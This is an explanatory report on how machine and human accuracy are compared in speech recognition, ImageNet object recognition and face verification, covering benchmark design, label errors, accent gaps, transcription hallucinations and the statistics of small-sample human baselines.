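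Developers never receive the recordings. They submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it and publishes averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and non-American accents. It withholds the score for each set so that developers can't raise their average by concentrating on one supplier or one accent. This also means a customer in Delhi can't see how well a system handles Indian English, because the Indian English score is averaged with the British, Australian and Canadian ones.

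The default average also excludes the private sets, although visitors can include them and see how the ranking changes. Hugging Face left them out because a developer who had trained on similar data from Appen or DataoceanAI might have an advantage. Wei Chu, a researcher, pressed this point in a comment on the announcement, saying that both suppliers sell speech data to the companies that build recognisers. Chu added that good open datasets get overlooked because their creators have no sales teams. One of the announcement's authors agreed that there was a conflict of interest and gave it as the reason for the default.

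Hugging Face has asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients, and it weights the two suppliers equally to limit the advantage of developers who have bought data from one of them. Equal weighting does little to limit the advantage of a developer who has bought from both. Leaving the private sets out of the default average avoids this problem, but the ranking that most visitors see still depends on recordings that anyone can train on.

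The choice of accents was also narrow. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, criticised the public sets as dominated by North American and British speech. The leaderboard added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). It has also added Indian English and Hindi sets with 4,888 speakers, according to Plushcap's *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*. These sets have public and private parts with different speakers.

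### Listeners and machines on the same material

Two studies from 2026 compared recognisers directly with people, and they point in opposite directions.

At the University of Hamburg, de Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences mixed with background noise. The noise ranged from slightly louder than the voice to about a tenth of its power. The participants could pause and replay each recording, and they marked whatever they couldn't understand with a tag. The table shows the share of words that they and some of the recognisers got right:

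| | Quiet | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 (NVIDIA) | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Whisper Base, English version | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |

Wav2vec2 was slightly more accurate than the human listeners in quiet but 15 points less accurate in noise, so parity on clean recordings did not predict parity on noisy ones. Parakeet and the larger Whisper models, which were trained on far more speech, much of it noisy, kept nearly all of their accuracy in noise. One system made a third as many errors as the listeners, which is a large lead.

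It is less clear how far the result extends. The test had only 30 recordings, averaging 11 seconds, and each participant transcribed three of them in noise, for a total of 60 noisy transcripts. The participants were not trained transcribers, and the paper does not report how many were native English speakers. Careful professionals, like those IBM used on Switchboard, would probably have done better. The sentences were also read aloud and only loosely connected, so participants could not use the context of a conversation to work out a missing word.

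The second comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which recorded American religious radio stations in July 2025. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) compares the machine transcripts with human transcripts of 599 usable clips, just over nine hours of audio. The machine's WER was 5.14%. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human versions differed by 2.57%.

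The machine's figure of 5.14% is twice the human figure of 2.57%, a gap the researchers call modest, and the true ratio may be larger. Two transcripts differ wherever either transcriber makes a mistake. If each person gets a share h of the words wrong, and their mistakes rarely coincide, the two transcripts differ on about 2h of the words. So 2h = 2.57%, and h is about 1.3%. By the same reasoning, the machine's 5.14% includes the reference transcriber's 1.3%, which leaves about 3.9% for the machine's own errors, three times the human rate. This estimate is rough because the human figure rests on a sixth of the clips and both people will have got some of the same words wrong.

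The machine was Whisper Large v3 Turbo, which beat the listeners in Hamburg but was no longer a leading system. In March its average error rate on the leaderboard was 7.83%, and the first-placed system made about 30% fewer errors. A similar reduction on the radio clips would still leave the machine behind the human listeners. Its error rate also varied by programme and was 3.9% of words in sermons and services, compared with 7.6% in phone-ins.

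### Accents, dialects and children

An average error rate can hide a large gap between groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) reported that commercial recognisers made more errors with Black Americans' speech than with white Americans'. Harrington and colleagues still cite the paper as evidence that a speaker's ethnicity affects recognition, and note that researchers often attribute such gaps to too little speech from the affected group in the training data.

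Newer tests cover more groups and newer systems. The tests described below have no human baseline, so they show which speakers a machine transcribes badly, but not how well a person would transcribe the same speakers.

Beck and colleagues at the speech company AppTek recorded 129 hours of role-played calls between customers and call-centre agents, in 14 accents with 10 to 16 speakers each. They commissioned the calls for their tests, so no system could have trained on them. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B did best of the 12 open models they tested.

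| Accent | WER, best model | WER, average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| General US | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Southern US | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Irish | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| Canadian | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| African American Vernacular | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| South African | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| British | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Mexican | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| Welsh | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 13.9% |
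| Singaporean | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 14.1% |

The best model made about 40% more errors on speakers of African American Vernacular English than on speakers of General US English, and the average gap across models was similar. The disparity reported in 2020 therefore persists, at least among open models. Error rates were even higher for British speakers, which is surprising for an accent so common in films and broadcasts. The ten British speakers may have spoken less clearly or had worse microphones. Human scores on the same calls would show whether people also find these speakers hard to understand.

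Systems with the same leaderboard average can also perform differently on the call-centre recordings. In March, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B and IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 8B both averaged 5.76% on the leaderboard, but their error rates on the recordings were 8.3% and 11.9%. Part of this gap came from the software that cut the calls into segments, but the gap was still 2.6 points when people marked the segments by hand.

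Short answers are even harder to recognise, because the model has no neighbouring words to use as context. For *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) had 138 adults from 54 countries, most of them non-native speakers, read aloud the kind of answers that learners give in educational apps. Across eight models, the WER was 7% to 24% on whole sentences and 34% to 68% on single words. It was roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers. Playing the model the question before the answer lowered the error rate, but it also made the model more likely to "correct" a wrong answer. That would be a serious fault in a reading app, which has to detect when a child says "in the motion" instead of "in the ocean".

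Three English tutors judged whether the pronunciation in 402 of the recordings was acceptable. Whisper, the best model on this measure, made errors on about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted. This only approximates a human comparison, because accepting someone's pronunciation of "car" is easier than writing down an unknown word from its sound alone, which the model had to do. The recordings also came from only two speakers, and the tutors disagreed on about a third of them.

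Results for children depend heavily on age. In mid-2025 the data-science company DrivenData tested a medium-sized Whisper model from 2022 and a version of it adapted to children. *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) reports error rates of 13% to 17% for pupils in grades 3 to 5 and 70% to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. In one dataset of 40 children aged three to five, Whisper's error rate was 73% for those who spoke African American English and 55% for the others.

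These figures are already out of date. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents a new open model trained on a larger collection of children's speech. Its error rate is 31% at ages three to four, about 10% from five to eleven and 5% from twelve upwards. The recordings differ from those in the earlier test, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of the improvement. Strangers often struggle to understand three-year-olds too, and the comparison included no adult transcribers, so it doesn't show how many of the model's errors at that age a careful listener would avoid.

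### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text that nobody spoke, an error known as hallucination. Models such as Whisper predict likely words from the sound and the preceding text, so their output may still read well when the sound is poor. Of the recognisers De Oliveira and colleagues tested, the Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most in heavy noise.

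Average WER is a poor guide to this danger, partly because it can penalise invented words no more than omitted ones. If a lorry drowns out ten words, a transcriber who leaves a gap gets ten deletions, and a machine that invents ten words gets ten substitutions. Both count as ten errors, and the machine scores better if one of its invented words happens to be right. It gets more errors than the transcriber only if it invents more words than were lost.

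Averaging over recordings can exaggerate a rare failure or nearly erase it. In a set of 676 recordings, the size of the Hamburg researchers' larger test, the one file on which Whisper reached a WER of 2,161% would add 3.2 points to the mean. The researchers capped each recording's WER at 100% to prevent such distortions, which would reduce that file's contribution to 0.15 points. The capped average better describes typical performance, but it doesn't show that the system broke down on one file.

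Harrington and colleagues examined by hand the errors made by CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper designed to hallucinate less. They tested it on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings were of good quality, and about 10% of the transcript was wrong. The only clear case resembling hallucination was a fifteen-word utterance that the system transcribed twice.

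The researchers also found 69 passages that they could not make out, despite their training in phonetics. The system produced text for 57 of them without marking it as less reliable than the rest. Some of these guesses may be right, but the researchers had no reference to score them against, so they excluded all 69 passages from the error count behind the 10% figure.

Ordinary mistakes can be just as hard to spot. About a quarter of the system's substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like what the speaker had said. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", which might matter a great deal in a police interview. Organisations usually rely on a person to check such transcripts, but in a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrongly transcribed place names and pronouns.

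The Open ASR Leaderboard now separately measures one kind of serious error, the mistranscription of exact values such as phone numbers and file paths. The test, added in December 2026, uses 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 of these values. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER of about 10% on it. Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%.

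## Object recognition: ImageNet and the 5.1% human error

Early in 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, just below the human error rate of 5.1%, and claimed to be the first to surpass human performance on it. The 5.1% came from one person, who had labelled 1,500 images. Other researchers have since tested more people, corrected the labels and built a second test set. By their measures, the most accurate trained person was still ahead of the most accurate model in 2020 but had fallen behind by 2022, except on inanimate objects, where the two were about equal.

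### The task and the two annotators

The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for developing systems and 100,000 test images with hidden labels. The 1,000 categories include "abacus", "cowboy boot" and "guacamole". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list now has about 120 breeds.

Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who mostly failed because they didn't know the right category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who first practised on validation images. The annotators saw each test image beside the full list of categories, with similar ones grouped together and 13 example photographs for each. They could scroll through the list or search it, and picked five categories per image.

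The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258. GoogLeNet, the system that won the 2014 contest, labelled the same images.

| | Images | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet had a higher error rate than one human annotator and a lower one than another, a few months before Microsoft's claim. The first annotator's 5.1% error rate became the human baseline for ImageNet. It was the better choice because the second annotator had practised much less and labelled far fewer images, but it reflects the performance of only one well-prepared person.

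Both annotators had labelled 204 of the images. If an image counts as correct when either of them got it right, their error rate on these is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues call this human figure "optimistic", and it is very optimistic, because this scoring gives the pair up to ten guesses and uses the reference label to choose between their answers, much as Baidu kept the better of two transcripts. A real pair would have to agree on five guesses without seeing the label. The 2.4% also amounts to only five images, two of which the researchers thought had wrong labels.

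### What the person and the machine got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted most of the first annotator's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 errors by cause:

| Cause | Person | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Forgot that the category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example photographs | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the image | 12 | 24 |
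| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong reference label | about 5 | about 5 |

The annotator's most common problem was a lack of specialist knowledge. Few people can tell 120 breeds of dog apart, and it is hard to learn a breed from 13 photographs. If all the example Kelpies are black, an annotator may rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet, by contrast, was trained on at least 732 images of each category.

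The annotator made 18 of the errors by forgetting that a category was on the list, and could usually see that the label fitted once someone pointed it out. Without these errors, the human error rate would have been 3.9%, well below Microsoft's 4.94%.

GoogLeNet's errors had more to do with seeing. It missed an ant on the stem of a flower and sunglasses on a standing person. People can use context to identify such things. For example, a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. GoogLeNet also had trouble with plush toys, sketches, and photographs whose colours and contrast had been changed by filters. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues offered a possible explanation when they reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that networks which rely more on shape are more robust. A filter or a sketch alters an object's texture but leaves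 most of its shape intact.

### Microsoft's claim

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* achieved its 4.94% error rate by combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, so none of the six beat the human figure on its own. The combined system made no errors in 113 categories, but its error rate was 49% on letter openers, 38% on spotlights and 36% on restaurants.

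The paper's title includes the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", but the researchers qualify this claim in the text. They explain that the human figure came from one practised annotator using a special interface on a sample of 1,500 images. They add that their result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. They also note that the machine had an advantage in identifying breeds and species, since most people recognise a komondor as a dog and a coucal as a bird, but few can name the breed or the species.

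### How much 1,500 images can show

The difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is about two images in 1,500. The human figure is an estimate from a sample, and another 1,500 images would have given a slightly different one. For an error rate p on n images, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 5.1% ± 1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 5.1% ± 1.1 points

The annotator's true error rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% is well within that range, so the data do not show whether its system was better or worse than the annotator. A system would need an error rate below about 4% to be clearly better, which the winner of the 2015 contest achieved with 3.57%. However, the interval accounts only for chance in the choice of images. The choice of annotator made a much larger difference, since the second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%.

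A paired test can detect smaller differences, because it compares the two sides image by image. The first annotator and GoogLeNet labelled the same 1,500 images with these results:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Person wrong | 46 | 30 |

Only the 118 images that one got right and the other got wrong help to decide which is better. The person got 72 of them right and the machine got 46. If the two were equally good, each of these images would be like a coin toss, and the person would get about 59 right, with a standard deviation of √118 / 2, or 5.4. The person's 72 is 2.4 standard deviations above that. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

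McNemar's test compares a person and a machine using the images that only one of them classified correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues instead compared the error rates of the first annotator and GoogLeNet as if they came from separate sets of images. Their method gives a probability of about 4.5% that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. Both tests favour the annotator, but McNemar's test does so more clearly. On the second annotator's images, only GoogLeNet was right 24 times and only the person was right eight times, an imbalance that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The Microsoft paper does not report its system's results on the first annotator's images, so McNemar's test cannot be used to compare its 4.94% error rate with the annotator's.

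### Several right answers for one image

Russakovsky and colleagues found only five wrong labels in their 1,500 images, too few to have much effect on a top-5 error of 5%. But by 2020, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess instead of five. The best systems were approaching 90%, and much of their remaining error came from images with several correct labels, of which ImageNet had recorded only one.

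ImageNet's labelling problems stem from how the organisers collected the labels. Crowd workers saw a photograph with one proposed category and judged whether it applied. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the problems. A photograph has only one label even if it shows several objects, such as a strawberry and an apple. A worker who sees a feather boa may accept "quill" if "feather boa" isn't proposed. Some pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

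The researchers collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images. Six networks proposed candidate labels, and the original label was always among them. If every network agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present. After the researchers dropped the images left with no label, 46,837 images remained, with 57,553 labels in total. A system's first guess now counted as correct if it matched any of an image's new labels.

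The original human labels for ImageNet are 90.02% accurate when measured against the new human judgements. Two networks scored slightly higher, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%. Some of the candidate labels came from BiT-L, which may have helped its score, but none came from Noisy Student.

The networks had also learned which label ImageNet's labellers tended to choose when several were valid. For example, most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking a valid label at random would match ImageNet's label on about 30% of the photographs in the "desktop computer" category, but Noisy Student matched it on 71%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports that people are also more likely to agree with the predictions of more accurate models, so the progress did not come only from learning the labellers' tendencies.

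### A second test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their systems on the same validation images for years. To see how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 images, for their paper *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the original images, and gave crowd workers the same instructions as for the original dataset.

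Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best system dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 contest winner.

Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts. Let E be a system's measured error on a test set, and D its error on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. Then

E(new) − E(old) = [E(new) − D(new)] + [D(new) − D(old)] + [D(old) − E(old)]

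The first bracket is the luck of drawing the new images, which is at most about one point with 10,000 of them. The last is the effect of tuning systems on the old images. Tuning does not appear to explain the drop, because the most recent systems, which came after the most tuning, did not lose the most accuracy. The ranking hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. This leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two kinds of image. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost exactly the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

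The two sets differed in difficulty even though they had been matched by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image showed its category, to prevent this. A frequency based on few votes is noisy, so some images will score highly by luck and be harder than their scores suggest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias. They estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

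### Five trained people

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people also do worse on the new images, which neither analysis had done. The year-long experiment also gave ImageNet a much better human baseline. Three of the researchers first reviewed every distinct answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 old and new images and marked each answer as right or wrong, so an image could have several valid labels.

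After a six-month break, those three and two colleagues trained for the human test. They practised on particular animal families, consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. Each then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order, with 100 example photographs per category for reference. The median labeller spent 36 hours on the task. People and machines each had one guess per image, and any valid label counted as correct.

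| Accuracy | All, old images | All, new images | Objects, old images | Objects, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, an older network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

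On the old images, the best network, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs, beat two of the five people and lost to three. Person E's lead of 18 images is probably real, since McNemar's test gives a 3.7% probability of a difference this large by chance. Shankar and colleagues also estimate that all five people were three to nine points better than the networks of early 2015, when Microsoft made its claim. This shows that the 5.1% was far from the best people can do, but it doesn't refute Microsoft's comparison on its own terms, because these people had trained far more thoroughly than the annotator behind the 5.1% and were scored differently.

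On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people beat the best network on both sets, including person A, who was well behind it overall. Animals, especially dogs, lowered the human averages. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

One concern is that the researchers helped write the labels used to score them. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images during the first review. D and E had not, yet both beat the best network, so memory does not explain the human lead. All five took part in a final review of the answers, in which they could not look up their earlier answers and random network predictions were mixed in. Because they shared one guide to the categories, their answers may still have matched the final labels more often in doubtful cases than an outsider's would have.

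### Why machines did worse on the new images

Trained people scored about equally well on both sets, with differences of less than one point, so the new images were not noticeably harder for them. The networks scored five to eight points lower on the new images, even after the labels were corrected so that any valid label counted.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much more of the drop to the labels. By their count, about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. A system that correctly names one object in an image is therefore more likely to miss the official label on the new set. Across 315 networks, top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and by less than one point for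 78 of the networks.

The weakness of this analysis is that the two sets of labels came from projects with different methods. Beyer and colleagues collected the labels for the old images, while those for the new images came from an earlier project of Anzaku's. Part of the difference between 16% and 48% may therefore reflect more generous labelling of the new images. The experiment by Shankar and colleagues avoids this problem because the same people reviewed both sets. They found several valid labels for 30.0% of the old images in their sample and 34.4% of the new ones, a much smaller difference.

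Images with several valid labels probably explain about half of the original drop for the 2020 networks, since accepting any valid label reduced it from 11–14 points to 5–8. The results for the 78 networks suggest that some later designs lose much less, but the uneven labelling makes it hard to say how much less. Anzaku and colleagues found that a difference remained after they accounted for the number of labels.

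### The mistakes that remained in 2022

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Google network, made on the 20,000 old images that Shankar's team had reviewed. The title refers to one of them, a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" but that the network called a bagel.

A panel of five researchers discussed any image on which they disagreed. In one photograph, the network labelled a car as a taxi, but the yellow colour was the only obvious sign that it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis and found the same model with the same style of number plate.

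The panel found that 298 of the 676 apparent errors were not clear mistakes, because the network was right, the image was ambiguous or the label was wrong. No longer counting these as errors raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 to be major errors, obvious to anyone who understood the categories. In one case, the network labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. In most of the other errors, the network confused similar categories, such as two breeds of large white dog.

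The researchers then compared ViT-3B and a stronger system, Greedy Soups, with person E on the 1,000 old images from the human test:

| Accuracy | All | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups made 14 errors and person E made 26, a difference of borderline significance in a paired test with so few images. ViT-3B's lead of four images could easily be luck, as could the person's lead over Greedy Soups on objects, which was about one image in 590. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the panel reviewed their mistakes a second time but not the person's. Even so, it is stronger evidence of a superhuman score than the 4.94% was, because the person had trained for months, the labels were better, and both sides had only one guess per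 image.

The panel also found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images have exact copies in the training set. Every copy has a different label from the original, because the organisers had removed duplicates only within each category. Contamination normally raises scores, but a network that memorised these training labels would get the validation images wrong. When the researchers removed the copies and retrained ViT-3B, its top-1 accuracy on the affected images rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

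As systems become more accurate, a smaller share of their mistakes seem to be serious. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence for this, but they studied only two networks in detail. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote software to sort errors in a similar way and applied it to 962 networks. The share of severe errors, meaning those the software could not attribute to similar categories, unusual examples or misleading context, fell sharply as accuracy rose. Networks trained on more data also made fewer severe errors than others with the same accuracy.

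### Whether machines and people fail on the same images

A model and a person with equal error rates may still fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often both are right or both are wrong on the same image with how often that would happen by chance, given their error rates. Chance agreement gives a value of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

For example, the first annotator and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 1,382 of the 1,500 images, or 92.1%. They would agree on 88.8% by chance, because each was right on most images. The error consistency is (92.1 − 88.8) / (100 − 88.8), or about 0.30. They were both wrong on 30 images, compared with about five expected by chance.

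Faulty labels probably inflate this figure, because humans and models alike fail on an image whose label is wrong or names a minor object in a cluttered photograph. If the 30 shared errors include the five images with wrong labels and all 12 of the annotator's errors on images with several objects, removing those 17 images would lower the error consistency to about 0.14.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues avoided most of these ambiguities by using a version of ImageNet with 16 broad categories. According to Peychev and colleagues' summary, the networks made remarkably similar errors to one another, but the consistency between their errors and people's was barely above chance.

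The experiment with five trained people supports the same conclusion. Shankar and colleagues found 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. There were only two images that every network and every person got wrong, and both showed dogs.

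## Face recognition: from web photographs to forensic examiners

In 2014 researchers claimed that an algorithm had matched faces in ordinary web photographs more accurately than people. The people were untrained crowd workers, and the test was easy. Better evidence came in 2018, when researchers gave four algorithms the same hard test as forensic examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations. The best algorithm scored slightly higher than the median examiner, and newer algorithms have since made no errors on a similar test. Both tests used photographs taken from the front, so the results may not hold for the blurred camera stills that police often work with.

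### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A modern system turns each face into a list of numbers, typically 512, and computes a similarity score from the two lists. It reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold.

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, was the standard verification benchmark for years. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, mostly from news sites, and its main test has 6,000 pairs. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, measured how well people do on it. For each pair, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how confident they were that the two photographs showed the same person, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

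The workers were nearly perfect on the original photographs. When the researchers blacked out everything except the face, accuracy fell to 97.53%, which became the usual human figure for LFW. When they instead hid the face and left the rest of the picture visible, the workers still got 94.27% of the pairs right, using clues such as hair and background. The researchers' best system got 85.29%, even with the faces visible.

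| | Accuracy on LFW | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People, whole photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| VGG-Face, 2015 | 98.95% | 63 |
| GaussianFace, 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| People, face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| DeepFace, 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| People, face hidden | 94.27% | 344 |
| Best system of Kumar and colleagues, 2009 | 85.29% | 883 |

Facebook's DeepFace, trained on four million photographs, came within 11 pairs of the human figure. The subtitle of *DeepFace* (2014), "Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance in Face Verification", was therefore accurate. The same year, *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported the first score above the human figure on the benchmark. Google's FaceNet and the University of Oxford's VGG-Face passed the human figure in 2015. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) lists a score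 of 98.95% for the better version of VGG-Face.

Kumar and colleagues had advised developers to ignore everything outside the face, so 97.53% was a reasonable figure to beat. But it is the accuracy of ten workers' pooled judgements, which was probably higher than a typical worker's alone. Some workers may also have recognised the politicians and athletes in the pictures, which would have made the task easier.

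### Larger galleries and hidden photographs

By 2015 LFW could barely distinguish good systems from better ones. It also could not measure the error that matters most in a large search, mistaking one person for another. Only half of its pairs, 3,000, show different people. A system that got all of them right could still have an error rate of up to about one in a thousand on such pairs, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, a search through 12 million photographs could return 12,000 false matches.

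*The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) mixed the test faces with up to a million photographs of strangers. When the researchers allowed very few false matches, the algorithms' verification rates fell by about 40% on average on photographs of celebrities. On a set that includes pictures of the same people at different ages, they fell by about 60% for every system except FaceNet. An earlier paper on the project, *MegaFace* (2015), came a year after the first superhuman score on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and concluded that people still seemed to do better than machines when false matches had to be very rare.

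Today's main tests come from the US standards institute NIST. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on visa photographs, mugshots and border images that the developers do not have. NIST reports two error rates, both of which depend on the threshold:

False match rate = pairs of different people that reach the threshold / all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person that fall below the threshold / all pairs of the same person

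Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. To compare systems, NIST fixes the false match rate at one in 100,000 or one in a million and reports how many true matches each system misses. The software company Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, summarises the results as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026):

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate, March 2023 | Best miss rate, October 2026 | Median miss rate, October 2026 |
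|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.001% | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 0.0001% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 0.0001% | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border | 0.0001% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and unattended kiosk | 0.001% | 3.94% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best miss rate on mugshots has hardly changed in three and a half years, so the leading developers have nearly saturated that part of the test. Image quality now affects accuracy much more than the choice among the best systems. The best miss rate on kiosk photographs, in which people often look down or stand partly out of the frame, is about 17 times that on mugshots. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in searches of good portraits to ageing, facial injuries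 and poor images.

Wrong labels had also inflated the error rates. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) explain in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that measured miss rates fell substantially because NIST switched in 2019 to a mugshot collection with more reliable identity labels.

These tests include no comparison with people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) places the accuracy of human examiners outside its scope.

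### Forensic examiners against four algorithms

In a separate experiment, NIST scientists and university researchers gave 184 people and four neural networks the same 20 pairs of photographs (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*). The people were a much stronger baseline than LFW's crowd workers. They included forensic examiners, who make detailed comparisons that courts may use as evidence; facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads; and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as controls.

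Everyone except the students had three months and could use image-editing tools. The examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual methods. Each participant rated every pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers checked that none of the algorithms had trained on photographs from the collection.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

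| Group | People | Median AUC | Algorithm with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | Second 2017 algorithm, 0.96 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | First 2017 algorithm, 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | First 2017 algorithm, 0.85 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 2016 algorithm, 0.76 |
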